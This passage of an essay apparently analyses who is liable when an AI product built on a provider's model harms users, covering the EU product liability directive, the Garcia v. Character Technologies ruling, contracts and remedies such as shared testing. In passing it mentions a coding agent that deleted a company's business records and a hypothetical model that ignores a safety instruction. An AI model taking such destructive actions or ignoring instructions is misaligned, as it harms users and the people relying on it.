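- If the tutor's software mixed up two pupils' records, the provider should find the defence easy to prove.
- If the model ignored a clear instruction about hazards and the output filter then missed the answer, the outcome is less certain. The provider could argue that every developer knows that models sometimes ignore instructions, so a product that depended on one was badly designed. The tutor company could reply that the model failed at a basic task.

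The provider has to prove this defence, so it fails if the records are too poor to show whether the tutor's design was at fault. A court can therefore reach a decision even when an investigator could not.

If both companies are liable, the parents can recover the full amount from either one. A court could award them €90,000 without first deciding how much of the damage each company caused. The company that paid could then try to recover a share from the other under national law. If the tutor company had gone bankrupt, the model provider would bear the whole cost.

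The directive also helps claimants with evidence. Once the parents have made a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the parents show that one is likely. Companies can challenge both presumptions, which may encourage them to keep logs of what the model received and what the filters decided for their defence. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence that a company has, so a company that never kept logs might not breach it.

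The definition of a defect matters to anyone who sells a guard model on its own. When a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to do so when deciding whether it is defective. Not every miss is a defect, because no filter catches everything. But a seller that advertised a 5% miss rate could find it hard to defend a 30% rate on the customer's own model.

Many AI failures fall outside the directive, which covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to most kinds of private property, and loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It wouldn't cover Moffatt's overpriced tickets or the business records that Replit's agent deleted. A child the tutor humiliated would have a claim only if the harm to her mental health was medically recognised.

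### The component parts doctrine and Google

American law has its own rule for companies that supply part of a product. A mother in Florida used it to sue Google over an app that Google didn't sell.

Sewell Setzer died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after months of intense conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google. The founders had developed a conversational language model at Google before leaving to start the company.

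In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out two ways in which a component's maker can be liable. The maker can be liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm. Even if nothing is wrong with the component, the maker can be liable if it "substantially participates" in building the component into the product, this makes the product defective, and the defect causes the harm.

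Google replied that Garcia had not shown that the app contained any Google technology. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida partly agreed. It reasoned that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had already made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had initially built the underlying model, contributed intellectual property, and provided computing services without which the app could not exist. The court held that these allegations were enough for the claim to continue.

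The court was deciding whether the case could proceed, so it had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Google disputed them, saying that it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case before anyone had proved or disproved the allegations. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties had 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. ABC17 News reports that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms weren't immediately available.

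The Character AI case is limited evidence about the liability of ordinary model providers. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* describes an unusually close relationship between Google and Character AI. The technology began at Google, left with Character AI's founders, and partly came back when Google licensed it and rehired key engineers. A provider that sells the same model to thousands of developers doesn't help design each product. The court also cited an earlier case in which designing car seats with the carmaker was not enough to count as substantial participation.

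An ordinary provider might be more exposed to the first kind of liability, because it certainly supplies a component. A claimant would then have to show that the model itself was defective. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety mostly depends on how people use a model would make that difficult. The claim would be easier to prove if the model failed at something every product needs, such as following a plain instruction not to discuss sex with children.

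The American rule protects component makers more than the EU directive does when the fault lies in how the parts fit together. In Florida, the claimant has to show that the supplier took a substantial part in the integration. In the EU, once the claimant shows that the component was defective, the supplier has to prove that the finished product's design caused the defect.

The Florida court also had to decide whether an app can be a product. It allowed the product claims only where they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, and not the ideas expressed in the conversations. A claim about a missing age check or output filter may therefore be stronger than a claim about a particular sentence, even if that sentence caused the harm. Most of those design choices are part of the wrapper.

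### What contracts pass downstream

Contracts between providers and developers also set rules, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for products that serve children. A provider can enforce its terms by cutting off a developer's access, as OpenAI did to the maker of the talking bear. This can protect future users, but it doesn't compensate anyone already harmed.

A clause like OpenAI's, which makes developers solely responsible for lawful use, can determine which company ultimately bears a loss. But under the directive, no contract can limit a company's liability to an injured person, so an injured child's parents could still sue the provider.

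If the tutor company instead buys its guard model from a small start-up, the two companies can agree that the tutor company gives up its right to recover money from the start-up, and that agreement is valid under the directive. The tutor company would then have to pay for the guard's defects, although it may know much less about them than the start-up does. In return, it should ask for a lower price or better test results.

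A provider can also use its terms to avoid some duties under the AI Act. If the original provider of an AI system has clearly ruled out turning it into a high-risk system, the provider doesn't have to help whoever does so. Schnurr points out that the Act doesn't specify what form this restriction must take, or whether the provider must enforce it with technical measures. If a sentence in the terms is enough, many providers will presumably include one. It's also unclear whether a provider that has ruled out high-risk uses still has the separate duties of a component supplier, for which the Act has no such exception.

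### Duties without access, and uses nobody upstream can see

Developers can object that these arrangements make them responsible for things they can't examine. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) develop this objection in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. They argue that AI products increasingly come from chains of companies connected by flows of data, and that the outcome depends on how these companies' services work together. Each company can see only part of the chain, and they call the limit of a company's view its "accountability horizon".

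CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that as supply chains grow more complex, the provider of a high-risk system may be unable to identify all its suppliers, let alone sign a contract with each.

Model providers can reasonably reply that only the developer knows what the product is for. Schnurr considers it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for a provider with many API customers to monitor every use. Even a provider with few customers may have little idea how they have integrated its system. The AI Act also doesn't appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider.

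Both sides are right, but about different information. Even without the model's weights, the tutor company can send the complete tutor thousands of questions and count the harmful answers. It also chooses the tutor's users, writes the system prompt and sets the permissions. It seems fair to hold the company responsible for this testing and these choices.

But the tutor company cannot find out by testing what the provider will change next month, whether a hidden detector provides part of the protection, or what the model learned in training. It would be unfair to hold the company alone responsible for a change the provider didn't announce.

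The provider's reply is also weaker for hosted models than for downloaded ones. A hosting provider's machines receive every system prompt, and a prompt that begins "You are a tutor for children aged ten to fifteen" reveals much about the use. Privacy rules may prevent the provider's staff from reading individual conversations, but the provider could still ask customers what their product is for when they open an account. The maker of an open-weight model has no comparable opportunity to learn how the model will be used.

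### What might close the gap

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. CERRE proposes that companies that already have contracts with each other share information at three levels: public, confidential, and, for the most sensitive information, available only to regulators. It also suggests that the AI Office write voluntary model contract terms. For the tutor company, the most useful disclosures would be the safeguards that were active during the provider's tests, the results for each kind of harm, and advance notice of changes. Even excellent disclosure would not show how the model behaves with the tutor's prompt, because the provider has never tested the two together.

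Shared testing addresses this problem. The provider could let the tutor company try a new model version before withdrawing the old one, and the company could give the provider invented conversations typical of its users. The main difficulty is cost, since a provider with 100,000 customers can't run a separate test programme for each. It could begin with products for children, or with groups of customers whose products are similar.

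Incident reporting can reveal causes that no single company could find. Suppose ten homework products use model A and ten similar ones use model B. If the makers of seven of the first ten report dangerous answers in long conversations and the makers of the second ten report none, the model is probably involved. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and separate reporting rules apply to high-risk systems. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* notes that some providers of high-risk systems must now report directly to the AI Office. A tutor that isn't high-risk falls outside those rules. Reports are also much less useful if they don't include the model version and the active filters.

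Of these remedies, only joint liability gets an injured child compensated. It also gives both companies a financial reason to disclose information, test together and keep records, since either may have to pay for a failure the other could have prevented. But a large provider might refuse to serve small companies that make products for children, or charge them much more, because of the risk. Some of those companies might then switch to a downloaded open-weight model, whose use no provider would monitor. The right to recover money from the other company reduces this danger, but it's worth little when that company is a start-up with no money. Regulators could require such start-ups to carry insurance, and the insurer would then also have a reason to ask how they tested the tutor.
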